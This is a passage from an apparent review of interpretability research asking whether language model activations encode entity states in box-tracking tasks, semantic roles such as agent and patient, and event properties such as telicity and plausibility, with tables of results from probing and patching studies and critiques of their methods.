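4. The tag lowers the score of "coin", so the model answers "the ring" and leaves out a coin that nobody touched.

A model that represented the two coins as separate individuals would remove one and keep the other.

Tang and colleagues wrote 300 prompts for each of three situations in which a tag of this kind should cause errors. In the prompts where the model wrongly dropped the object, they erased the tag at the object's name in the removal sentence. The table gives the share of prompts with this error and the share of those in which erasing the tag brought the object back.

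| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: errors (%) | Repaired (%) | Llama-3.1-70B: errors (%) | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box it isn't in | 84 | 66 | 49 | 59 |
| Two boxes hold objects with the same name | 56 | 73 | 27 | 74 |
| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62 | 24 | 1 | 50 |

These failures are strong evidence for the tag because the researchers predicted them from the activations before testing. The case of two objects with one name is the most convincing. The case where a text says to remove the hat from Box 0 but the hat is in Box 3 is less convincing, because a human reader might assume that the writer got the number wrong and take the hat out anyway. The repair rates are somewhat optimistic, since they come from whichever single layer worked best.

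The bottom row fits less well. Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails when an object comes back, but it would fail often if the tag ignored the order of events. (Its repair rate there is based on about three prompts.) In the larger model, a later "put" must somehow override an earlier removal. Tang and colleagues also suspect a weaker mechanism specific to each box, since removing an object from the box in question lowered its rank more than removing it from another box did. They could not trace how the tag reaches the final answer.

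### A swap applied at the question

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a different kind of change in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Boxes R, S and T hold a rabbit, a sock and a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what is in R. If the model updated its record at the swap, it would store the sock with Box R from then on. The alternative is that the original record stays as it was and the model keeps a rule for reading it. If the three pairs have order tags 0, 1 and 2, the rule is

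ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

For a question about Box R, the model starts with tag 0, which the rule changes to 1. It then retrieves the sock, which has had tag 1 all along.

Activation patching supported the rule. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the word "sock" in the opening description, without passing through the boxes named in the swap. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence, and the model combined it with the information about the sock near the end. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap. If the model had a complete updated record at that point, the patch should have changed the answers about all the boxes. It mainly affected the answer about one box, while a patch at the last token before the answer had a stronger effect on all of them. The model therefore has some information about the swap before the question, but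 mostly applies it afterwards.

In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89 per cent of these questions, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of the same size. The Gemma models seem to match a tag in the question with a tag in the description, but in the Llama models, changing the question's tag had little effect.

The task is easy because the main experiments use one swap and the objects are single tokens. This ease makes the evidence useful, because three of the four models answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly without a complete updated record. Failure at the task therefore can't explain why they lack one.

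### Models trained to track state

Transformers can learn to combine changes across layers if their training task requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to output the current order after each rearrangement. Some of the models were already pretrained on ordinary language and some were not.

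Applying one rearrangement per layer would take about a hundred layers, far more than these models have. They used a shortcut instead. The result of four rearrangements is the same however one groups them:

a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

One layer can therefore combine neighbouring pairs, the next can combine pairs of pairs, and so on. After l layers, an activation can summarise the last 2ˡ rearrangements, so seven layers cover all 100. Both probing and patching results matched this pattern. The length of sequence for which probes could read the correct order grew roughly exponentially with depth. Some models also used a heuristic, first computing whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even to rule out half of the possible orders. None of the models seemed to process the changes one at a time.

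Tang and colleagues suspect that the difference from their own results comes from how the text describes the changes. In the box task, every operation names the object it affects, and the answer is a word already in the prompt. A model can find the relevant mentions when the question comes, with little need to compute intermediate states. In the rearrangement task, an instruction such as "exchange the first and third objects" identifies the objects only by position, so the model can't skip the earlier changes. The training also differs, since the small models had to give the full state after every step, which ordinary text seldom requires.

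Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but Kim and Schuster's task includes a variant that could test it, where an operation moves "the contents of Box 2" without naming them. If explicit names make tracking unnecessary, a model that succeeds on this variant should show more signs of intermediate states.

The results from the small models also show a limitation of the layer test on CodeLlama. That test looked for earlier states of the box. A model that combined changes in pairs would store the joint effect of several changes, and might never represent the earlier states at the final token. The test is therefore evidence against CodeLlama applying the changes one by one, but it can't rule out that CodeLlama combines them in groups.

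### How far the negative result reaches

The evidence against a running account comes from a few open models, the newest being Gemma 3, from 2025. The probe results come from only two, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, and neither performed the task well when probed. Tang and colleagues gave them no worked examples. Under that condition, CodeLlama gave the complete contents of a box correctly in less than 30 per cent of prompts, even excluding empty boxes. Llama-3.1-70B managed between 26 and 56 per cent, depending on how many changes the box had gone through. With two worked examples, its accuracy rose to 91 per cent after one change and 57 per cent after seven. A model may represent more of the situation when it performs better. The researchers found signs that worked examples alter the removal mechanism in CodeLlama, but they didn't repeat the global probes with worked examples.

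Behavioural results for stronger models don't settle whether their representation of an entity follows changes in its state. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave short stories to 48 people and a range of models. As the stories grew from one object in one place to three objects moving among three places, people's accuracy on open questions fell from 87 to 65 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B stayed close to perfect. But the questions were about where an object ended up, and the last sentence mentioning it may often be enough to answer them. A model that looks up an object's location only when asked, without updating its representation during the story, would do well on such stories.

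Closed models can be studied only through their output. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and the open Llama 3 can track state, especially when they write out their reasoning, while older models often tracked it well at first but failed after a certain number of steps. Written reasoning can provide the running record of the state that the activations seem to lack. Once the model has written "Box 1 now contains the coat and the ring", it can attend to that sentence and ignore the operations before it.

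The probes were also linear, and each took a single activation as input. Tang and colleagues tried other tokens in the question, as well as the full stop after the last operation, but none gave better results than the final "the". The model could still encode the state nonlinearly, or spread the information over the whole prompt, with the original contents represented at one place and each change at another. Oh and Demberg's results suggest something like the latter. The model would then have all the information it needs to work out the current state of every box, but a probe could not read that state from any single activation.

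## Do activations record who did what to whom?

A model hardly needs grammar to work out what went where in "Put the ring into Box 1", because boxes don't go into rings. For many other events, knowing what the participants are isn't enough. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same words, the same two participants and the same kind of event. They differ only in their semantic roles, meaning which participant is the agent and which is the patient. Without the roles or other information, a model couldn't tell which of them was hurt.

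Neither word order nor grammar gives the roles directly. These sentences all describe the same bite:

| Sentence | First noun | Subject of the verb | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man | dog | dog | dog |
| It was the man that the dog bit | man | dog | dog |
| The man was bitten by the dog | man | man | dog |

If researchers test a probe only on sentences like the one in the top row, they can't tell whether it finds the agent, the subject or the first noun.

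### Reversed and reworded sentences

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out that natural text probably contains few hard cases, since a reader can often guess the roles from what is plausible. They therefore wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could have done the saving. They compared each with a passive version that keeps the roles ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active version that reverses them ("The author saved the lawyer"). Two control versions replaced the words with near-synonyms such as "attorney" and "rescued". One kept the roles and the grammar, and the other changed both.

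The models were BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all from 2023 or earlier. Denning and colleagues left out models that had also learned from human feedback, because they wanted to know what word prediction alone teaches. They took the activation at the full stop, or in BERT at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They rescaled each entry by its usual mean and spread, so that a few large entries couldn't dominate, and then computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

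cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

This is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

In all four models, the reversed sentence ("The author saved the lawyer") was more similar to the original than the passive one was. But 117 people who rated pairs of these sentences for similarity judged the passive closer to the original. They rated the reversed sentence no closer to the original than the control sentence with different words, different grammar and reversed roles.

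Grammar therefore affects the overall similarity of these activations more than roles do, but the activations could still record the roles. For example, an activation might have only two entries, one that is 3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one, and another that is 1 if the lawyer is the agent and −1 if the author is.

| Sentence | Activation | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
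| The lawyer saved the author | (3, 1) | 1 |
| The author saved the lawyer | (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | (−3, 1) | −0.8 |

The reversed sentence is again closer to the original than the passive sentence is, but the sign of the second entry always indicates the agent.

Some of the difference may also come from vocabulary, since the reversed sentence has the same words as the original while the passive adds "was" and "by". The comparison with people is loose, because a similarity rating is more like a model's output than like its activations. Denning and colleagues acknowledge this and note that other researchers have decoded roles from human brain activity.

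### Twelve ways to describe one gift

To test whether some part of the activation encodes the roles, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether two sentences have the same agent. With only simple active and passive sentences, a classifier could succeed without role information, because the agents match if the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by". The researchers therefore used twelve structures, ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They subtracted one sentence's activation from the other's and trained a linear classifier on the differences. They used ten structures for training and the remaining two for testing, and repeated this for every choice of two.

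The classifier's accuracy was mostly below 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. In the best layer, GPT-2's fifth, it ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which two structures the researchers held out. This range suggests that the classifier had learned something about particular constructions instead of the roles.

However, the low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear classifier is poorly suited to this question. Subtracting the two-entry activations above gives a role entry of 0 when the agents match and 2 or −2 when they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. No single cut-off separates 0 from both 2 and −2. Unless the pairs are ordered so that only one sign occurs, this classifier could fail even if an ordinary probe could identify the agent of every sentence.

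Attention heads gave clearer results. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head sets how much every token draws on the others. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on ten attention weights per sentence, covering the verb and the nouns. The best head, in layer 11, reached 79 per cent and did about equally well whether the two sentences had similar or very different grammar. In most of the twelve structures, the verb and the word for the gift attended more to the giver than to the recipient. The recipient also attended more to the giver than the giver did to the recipient.

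This is good evidence that the head's attention follows roles and not just grammar. Denning and colleagues tested heads only in BERT, because their method needs attention in both directions and the other models attend only to earlier words. They also didn't change the head's attention to see whether BERT's predictions depend on it. The comparison with activations is uneven, because the attention weights came from words throughout the sentence and the activation came from a single token.

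### Neurons for agents and times

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied how much a model learns about roles from predicting text, and which neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) are involved. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them with questions about roles. For "The dog took a long walk in the park", the answer to "Who took a walk?" is the agent, and the answer to "Where did someone take a walk?" is the location. They used a linear probe to predict where the answer starts and ends in the sentence. The F1 score measures how much the predicted words overlap with the correct ones, with 100 for a perfect match.

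The researchers compared frozen pretrained layers with layers that still had their random starting values. They also fine-tuned whole models for comparison. The column headings give each model's size in millions of parameters, not counting the word vectors.

| | 0.4 | 3.2 | 18.9 | 56.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with random layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| F1 with pretrained, frozen layers | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
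| F1 after fine-tuning the whole model | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

Pretraining added 12 to 19 points. The layers were frozen, but the word vectors that feed into them were not, so those vectors could adapt to the task. In a stricter control, Griffiths and Musolesi also froze the word vectors, except the one for the token that separates the question from the sentence. The advantage of pretraining then fell to 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and was not significant in the two smaller ones. The models' layers seem to learn something about roles from predicting text, but much less than the table suggests.

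To find role-selective neurons, the researchers looked for the main directions along which the feed-forward activations vary. They kept the directions that separated the roles and chose the neurons, up to 20 per layer, that contributed most to those directions. They then disabled the neurons for one role, fine-tuned the model and measured the change in F1 on questions about that role.

| Disabled neurons | 0.4 | 3.2 | 18.9 | 56.7 |
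|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | −2.9 | −1.9 | +1.9 | +14.4 |
| Time | −2.4 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −4.9 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models but interfere in larger ones, while time neurons matter at every size. These numbers are fragile because each comes from a single training run and the models scored only about 3 to 13 on this test's agent questions even with all their neurons intact. Scores that low have little room to fall, and a chance gain is more likely.

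The same researchers ran a more reliable version of the experiment on existing models, with five runs each and randomly chosen neurons as a control, and didn't fine-tune the models after disabling the neurons. Disabling agent neurons lowered F1 by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small but only 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium. In three Pythia models of increasing size, F1 changed by −8.3, −1.5 and +0.5 points, and the last change is well within the variation between runs. So the agent neurons stop mattering as models grow, but there is no good evidence that they start to interfere. The time neurons were not consistently important either. Disabling them lowered F1 by 3.9 points in GPT-2 Medium but hardly at all in GPT-2 Small.

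Larger models may spread the roles over more neurons. In the smallest model, two or three of the four attention and feed-forward layers accounted for 80 per cent of the effect on agent questions, compared with about 21 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium. A limit of 20 neurons per layer also covers a smaller share of a larger model, falling from 4 per cent of a feed-forward layer in the smallest model to 0.7 per cent in the model with 56.7 million parameters.

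A neuron can also look role-selective without representing a role. The model's input included the question, and "when" asks for a time while "who" often asks for an agent. A neuron that detects the word "when" would be active mainly on time questions, and disabling it would worsen the answers to those questions. In the model with 3.2 million parameters, the agent neurons were mostly in the first two layers, where neurons have little to respond to besides the words.

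### Multiplying words by roles

If an activation does hold roles, it needs some way of attaching them to words. Paul Smolensky proposed one in 1990, the tensor product representation. Each word has a vector, each role has a vector, and the representation of a sentence multiplies each word by its role and adds up the products:

T = dog ⊗ subject + bit ⊗ verb + man ⊗ object

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the products in a matrix. In this formula, only the verb's vector determines the kind of event.

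To recover the word in a given role, one multiplies T by an unbinding vector. This vector has an inner product of 1 with its own role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. Suppose, leaving out the verb, that

dog = (1, 2), man = (3, 1)

subject = (1, 1), object = (0, 1)

The unbinding vectors are then (1, 0) for the subject and (−1, 1) for the object. The product dog ⊗ subject has the rows 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) and 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2). The table gives the rows of each matrix.

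| | The dog bit the man | The man bit the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's product | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, 3), (1, 1) |
| Object's product | (0, 3), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (0, 2) |
| Sum, T | (1, 4), (2, 3) | (3, 4), (1, 3) |
| T times (1, 0) | (1, 2), which is dog | (3, 1), which is man |
| T times (−1, 1) | (3, 1), which is man | (1, 2), which is dog |

Adding the word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences. The tensor products give the sentences different representations while still using the same vector for "dog" in each. Unbinding is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

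An activation is a vector, not a matrix, and its entries don't line up neatly with words and roles. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, therefore write the activation as

h = W vec(T) + b

where vec(T) lists the entries of T one after another, and W and b turn the list into an activation of the right length. This amounts to giving each role its own matrix, as in the remedy that Wattenberg and Viégas discuss for the duck and the capybara.

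Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to activations for 29,645 sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. For the language models, they used the final layer's activation at the full stop. They also tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as document search. The scores are for sentences left out of the fitting.

| Model | Type | R² |
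|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Embedding model | 0.90 |
| EmbeddingGemma | Embedding model | 0.92 |
| ModernBERT | Embedding model | 0.94 |

Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models fit less well because their training doesn't specifically require the activation at a full stop to summarise the sentence.

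A high R² doesn't prove that a model builds "actor as subject" from reusable parts. The sentences contain only 82 different nouns and verbs, while the fitted word vectors have 128 or 256 entries. W can therefore produce unrelated vectors for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", so the formula could also fit a model that had memorised every combination.

Zhang and McCoy got better evidence by fitting the formula without any sentences that had certain nouns as subject or certain others as object. On sentences with these withheld combinations, R² averaged 0.95, compared with 0.97 for familiar ones. They ran this test only on the embedding models. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) applied a similar formula to seven language models and report that it also extends to new combinations. For example, they can fit it to sentences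 in which "scientist" is never the subject and then use it on sentences in which it is.

### Deriving a probe from the formula

If the formula is right, it explains why linear probes can read the subject of a sentence. Zhang and McCoy derived a probe from the fitted formula in these steps:

1. subtract b from the activation and apply W⁺, an approximate inverse of W, to recover T;
2. multiply T by the unbinding vector u for the chosen role, which gives a word vector;
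3. take the inner product of that vector with every word's vector and choose the word with the highest score.

Each step that leads to the scores is linear, so together they make a single linear probe:

W_probe = F(uᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

b_probe = −W_probe b

F has one row for each word, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The derived probe needs no further training. On EmbeddingGemma, it identified the subject correctly in 100 per cent of sentences, compared with 99.8 per cent for a probe trained in the usual way. On ModernBERT, the derived probe was correct in 89.6 per cent and the trained probe in 99.3 per cent. Guessing among the occupations would be correct about 1 per cent of the time. The derived probes also largely matched the trained ones on the language models.

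Similar steps give a sparse autoencoder with one latent for each word in each position. "Actor as subject" and "actor as object" therefore have separate latents, even though the formula uses the same word vector for both.

### Subject or agent?

Every sentence in this test has the form "the … will … the …", so the subject is always the first noun and also what one would call the agent. (Calling it an agent is a stretch with "see", since an actor who sees a chef doesn't do anything to him.) Every score would be the same if the roles were called "agent" and "patient", or "second word" and "sixth word". Zhang and McCoy define their roles as grammatical positions and don't claim to have found semantic ones.

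One of their experiments does include a passive. The prompt is "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the model should answer "actor". To change the answer to "linguist", the researchers can patch in activations from a prompt about a linguist. They can also use the formula to calculate the change:

W vec((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

In all three language models, adding this change had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions, so the formula captures the difference that patching transfers. But the prompt mentions only two people, and the passive sentence has already used "student", so a model could answer "actor" by choosing the other person, without representing who saw whom.

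In an intervention that depends more on structure, McCoy and colleagues edit the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" moves from the subject's adjective position to the object's. The network then behaves as if the text had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Because only the arrangement of the words changes, this is causal evidence that the network uses the arrangement. However, the positions are still defined by grammar rather than by who did what to whom.

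Their materials for language models also include passive sentences, so they can be used to compare a formula based on grammatical roles with one based on semantic roles. McCoy and colleagues warn that a formula can fit well even if it contains distinctions that the network doesn't make. A formula that counts a letter's position from both ends, for example, would fit a network that records only its position from the left. Likewise, a formula with roles such as "subject and agent" would fit a model that records only the subject. It helps to compare the fit with that of a simpler formula. A formula that gave every letter the same role fitted poorly for networks that copy or reverse lists of letters, where order matters, but fitted well for networks that sort letters alphabetically, where the original order makes no difference.

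### Why the results differ

Denning and colleagues found little sign of roles at the full stop, while Zhang and McCoy could decode the subject and object there almost perfectly. These findings can both be right. Cosine similarity depends most on whatever varies most, which may well be the grammar when an active sentence is compared with its passive version. Zhang and McCoy's sentences all have the same grammar, so differences in the words account for much more of the variation. The decoding tasks also differ, since Denning and colleagues' classifier had to match agents across structures absent from its training data, whereas Zhang and McCoy's probes had to name the word in a fixed position.

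The activation at a full stop therefore seems to record which noun stood in which grammatical position, in a form that a linear probe can read easily. It is less clear whether it also records the agent independently of the grammar. A model may not need to store the agent if it can work it out when a question requires it, much as the models in the box task seem to gather an object's location only when asked. Heads like the one in BERT could help with this. Models must identify the agents in passive sentences somewhere, since most do well on questions about "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", one of the control sentences in Bogdan and Lindsey's two-subject test.

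The neuron experiments test whether a model depends on a few particular units. Probes can still be accurate in larger models, where agent neurons have less effect, because a linear probe can add up small contributions from thousands of entries.

A probe trained only on active sentences could help to distinguish grammatical subjects from agents when tested on passive ones. Given "The man was bitten by the dog", it should output "man" if it detects the subject and "dog" if it detects the agent. Researchers could then test whether the model uses this information by swapping the two nouns' activations along the probe's directions and asking the model who did the biting.

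## Do activations separate kinds of event?

A model may represent the dog as the biter but represent very little about biting. It might have a category that covers every bite, or it might encode only which words and sentence patterns usually occur with "bite".

### Verbs and nouns

Children learn most nouns before most verbs. Zhou, Tarr and Yurovsky (2023), in *Quantifying the Roles of Visual, Linguistic, and Visual-Linguistic Complexity in Verb Acquisition*, tested whether this is partly because verbs name less distinct categories. They collected examples of 210 nouns and 210 verbs from labelled photographs and from Wikipedia. An image model turned the photographs into vectors, and BERT did the same for the words in their passages. The researchers then calculated two averages:

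variability = distance from a word's examples to their own mean

discriminability = distance from a word's examples to the means of the other words

In the photographs, verbs varied more than nouns and were harder to tell apart. Dogs share a basic shape, while one walk can differ from another in the walker, the speed and the direction. In BERT, verbs varied about as much as nouns but were again harder to tell apart.

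This suggests that event categories lie closer together than object categories in BERT's activations, but distance, like cosine similarity, can miss a distinction that a probe would detect. The photographs also exaggerate the difference because each image of a verb included everyone and everything taking part, so some of the variety among examples of "ride" must come from the horses and bicycles.

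Zhou and colleagues also tested whether words with similar vectors in text have similar vectors in photographs. With one example per word, the correlation between the two patterns of similarity was 0.027 for nouns and 0.009 for verbs. Averaging eight examples of each kind raised it to 0.175 and 0.095. With enough examples, the correct pairing of words and images beat nearly all random pairings for both nouns and verbs. A category can therefore look indistinct because researchers measured it from too few examples.

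Models also seem to learn verbs from different evidence. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, trained small RoBERTa and GPT-2 models on about ten million tokens of speech to children, some on the original text and others on altered versions. One version kept the verb "eat" and the grammar but replaced other content words, so "you can eat your supper when it's cooked" became "you can eat your one when it's built". Another shuffled the words. A matching version for nouns kept a noun and replaced the words around it.

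The RoBERTa models then had to fill in a missing word, and the GPT-2 models had to give a real sentence a higher probability than the same sentence with a substitute word. Shuffling hurt performance on verbs more than replacing the neighbouring words did, while the reverse was true for nouns. Shuffling most affected mental verbs such as "think" and "want", lowering GPT-2's accuracy by 9 points, compared with 5 points for physical verbs such as "push".

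The models trained on shuffled text had never seen normal word order before the test, which might explain why they did badly, but not why nouns and verbs differed, since it was equally true when the test was on nouns. A more serious limitation is that the test measures whether a verb fits a sentence, which depends partly on grammar. For example, "Can you ___ me more?" needs a verb that takes a person as its object, whatever the verb means.

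Zhu and colleagues' result suggests a confound for studies of activations, though they did not examine activations themselves. "Think" and "know" take clauces ("Alice thinks that it rained"), while "push" and "bite" take objects. A probe that separates mental from physical verbs could be detecting these sentence patterns. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare verbs that name different kinds of event but appear in the same patterns.

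### Events with an end point

Verbs also differ in the course that an event takes over time, which linguists call aspect. Friedrich, Xue and Palmer (2022), in *A Kind Introduction to Lexical and Grammatical Aspect*, survey the distinctions that linguists make and the programs that try to detect them. The main ones are these:

| Kind | Example | Course in time |
|---|---|---|
| State | Alice knows the answer | Nothing changes |
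| Activity | Alice pushed a cart | A process with no built-in end point |
| Telic event | Alice ate an apple | A built-in end point, after which the event is complete |

Some telic events, such as writing a letter, consist of a process that leads to an end point. Others, such as arriving at a station, happen at a single moment.

Telicity, the property of having a built-in end point, belongs to the whole clause. "Alice ate an apple" is telic because the event ends when the apple is gone. "Alice ate apples" is not telic, since the sentence doesn't limit how many she eats. The usual test is to add a length of time, which English speakers introduce with "in" if the clause is telic ("ate an apple in an hour") and "for" if it is not ("ate apples for an hour"). Swimming across a lake is likewise telic, while swimming in a lake is not.

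To tell whether an event has an end point, the model has to combine the verb with its object, which makes telicity a useful test of composition. A feature for the word "ate" can't separate "ate an apple" from "ate apples". A feature for determiners such as "a" and "an" isn't enough either, because "pushed a cart" has a determiner but no end point.

However, a probe could do the combining itself. Suppose an activation records only which verb and which determiner the clause contains. A linear probe could give 2 points for "ate", 2 points for "a" or "an" and nothing for "pushed", and label a clause telic if it scores more than 3:

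| Clause | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| ate an apple | 4 | Telic |
| ate apples | 2 | Not telic |
| pushed a cart | 2 | Not telic |
| pushed carts | 0 | Not telic |

All four labels are correct, even though the activation contains no information about end points beyond the two words. This is clearer from the scores than from the labels, because adding a determiner raises the score by 2 for both verbs. If the probe were reading telicity that the model had already computed, the determiner should raise the score for "ate" but not change it for "pushed".

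### How far the verb alone goes

Early classifiers relied mainly on counts for each verb. Siegel and McKeown's 2000 classifier, which Friedrich and colleagues review, used counts such as how often a verb appears in the progressive ("was walking"), because verbs that often appear in that form tend to name activities.

In *Aspectuality Across Genre*, Kober, Stone and colleagues (2020) replaced these counts with static word embeddings. They trained a linear classifier on the vector for the verb, the sum of the vectors for the verb and its neighbours, or the sum for the whole sentence. The table gives the percentage of events that each version correctly labelled as telic or not.

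| Text | Always choosing the commoner label | Verb | Verb and neighbours | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General corpus | 82.0 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Image captions | 61.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| Phone conversations | 52.9 | 64.3 | 69.3 | 65.1 |

Context helped noticeably only in the phone conversations. In the general corpus, classifiers did best with the verb alone, but only about 70 of the roughly 570 verbs occurred with both labels, so a classifier could do well by learning which verbs are usually telic. Each form of a verb also had its own vector, so the verb alone included its tense, and English past tenses often describe completed events.

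Friedrich and colleagues report that BERT and similar models do well on the existing telicity datasets, but that it is unclear whether these models capture aspect. The static results show why accuracy alone can't answer that question. Researchers need to test verbs that occur both with and without an end point, and compare the results with the same static baseline used for places and dates.

### The unfinished gazebo

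If Alice was running, then Alice ran. But if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that he built one, because he may have given up. This contrast is called the imperfective paradox. Part of a run is itself a run, but doing part of the work on a gazebo doesn't amount to building one.

In *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, Ma and Miyao (2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 100 telic verbs and 100 activity verbs, each with and without an interruption, and told the models to judge by strict logic whether a claim was true, false or unknown. The accuracy ranges below cover all seven models.

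| Text | Claim | Correct answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athletes were running | They ran | True | 97–100 |
| They were running, but it started to hail | They ran | True | 85–98 |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo | He built it | Unknown | 0–47 |
| He was building it, but a storm destroyed the frame | He built it | False | 3–47 |

The models answered "true" to almost everything about running, but this doesn't show competence, because most of them did the same for the gazebo. Six of the seven models answered "true" for 94 to 100 per cent of the uninterrupted telic events, while Qwen2.5-7B did so for 53 per cent. Even when the text described an interruption that prevented completion, the models answered "true" in 46 to 75 per cent of cases.

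Changing the prompt mostly replaced one general rule with another. When Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to reason step by step, its accuracy on uninterrupted telic events rose from 2 to 67 per cent, but its accuracy on uninterrupted activities fell from 98 to 65. When it was prompted to imagine three ways in which the event might be interrupted, its accuracy was 97 per cent on the telic events and 0 on the activities. The model had gone from nearly always treating events as finished to rejecting even the inference that someone who was running had run.

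But not all models fail this way. The Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters treated every uninterrupted telic event as complete, while the one with 32 billion was right about 91 per cent of them and still accepted most of the activities. These models date from 2024, and larger current models may well do better. The standard of correctness also comes from theory, and Ma and Miyao acknowledge that people's judgements may differ from it. Someone who reads that a carpenter was building a gazebo might reasonably expect that he finished it.

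All these results concern the models' output. Ma and Miyao also compared activations, but in BERT, which was not among the seven models. They measured the cosine similarity between phrases such as "was building" and "built" for four classes of telic verb. The typical similarity was about 0.75 for verbs of creation, such as "build", and about 0.78 for verbs of motion to a goal, such as "cross". Yet the seven models made fewer mistakes with the motion verbs, whose two forms were more alike in BERT. Ma and Miyao conclude that the models represent the difference between an unfinished event and a finished one, but that an expectation of success in building projects overrides this difference in their answers.

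This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The correlation between similarity and error comes from four points (p = 0.07), one of which represents only eight verbs, and activations in BERT can't show what Llama represents. The measure also doesn't isolate completion. "Was building" and "built" are different words, so their vectors would differ even in a model that didn't represent end points. "Was running" and "ran" differ too, although the inference from the first to the second is valid. To support the right answer, an activation would have to encode the verb's form in combination with the clause's telicity.

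### Telicity from an hour

The test with "in an hour" and "for an hour" can be applied to a model's predictions. In *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition*, Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke (2026) added each phrase to sentences spoken by or to children and measured GPT-2's surprisal, which is higher the less probable a text is:

ΔS = average surprisal with "for an hour" − average surprisal with "in an hour"

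They labelled a sentence telic if ΔS was positive. On 200 sentences that three linguists had also judged, the labels agreed with the linguists 70.5 per cent of the time, or 87.5 per cent on a more lenient count. In the tally that gives the lower figure, the linguists judged 154 of the sentences not telic, so always answering "not telic" would have been right 77 per cent of the time. A second tally, with a different cut-off, counts far more of the sentences as telic, but GPT-2's labels did hardly better there than always choosing the more common answer. Many sentences were hard for the linguists too, and all three agreed on only 43.5 per cent of the 200.

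Xia and colleagues then predicted GPT-2's labels from 12 features of the text. For the children's speech, the prediction was perfect and depended mainly on whether a determiner followed the verb. For the adults' speech, the verb's class mattered more. They interpret this as a shift in how people learn telicity, from a simple grammatical cue to the verb's meaning. But the labels came from GPT-2, so the determiner rule may instead describe how GPT-2 labels children's short sentences. The rule mislabels "pushed a cart" as telic. A probe trained on such labels could score perfectly by detecting determiners.

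### From probable to inconceivable

For plausibility, unlike telicity, researchers have looked directly at the activations of several recent models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 sets of descriptions that differ only in their ending:

| Kind | Chilling a drink using … | Baking a cake inside … |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | an oven |
| Improbable | snow | an airfryer |
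| Impossible | fire | a freezer |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | a sigh |

An impossible event breaks a law of nature but could happen in a story with other laws, while an inconceivable event makes no sense in any world. People reliably sorted event descriptions into four categories, including these two. But they rated impossible and inconceivable events as equally unlikely, close to zero, so they must have used something besides likelihood to tell them apart.

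Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions in activation space that separate the categories. For each pair of categories, such as probable and impossible, they took the activations at the final full stop of matching sentences and averaged the differences:

v = average of (h_probable − h_impossible)

The method classifies two new sentences by computing the inner product of each sentence's activation with the vector v and labeling the sentence with the higher value as probable. It only ranks the two sentences against each other and provides no threshold for deciding whether a single sentence is possible.

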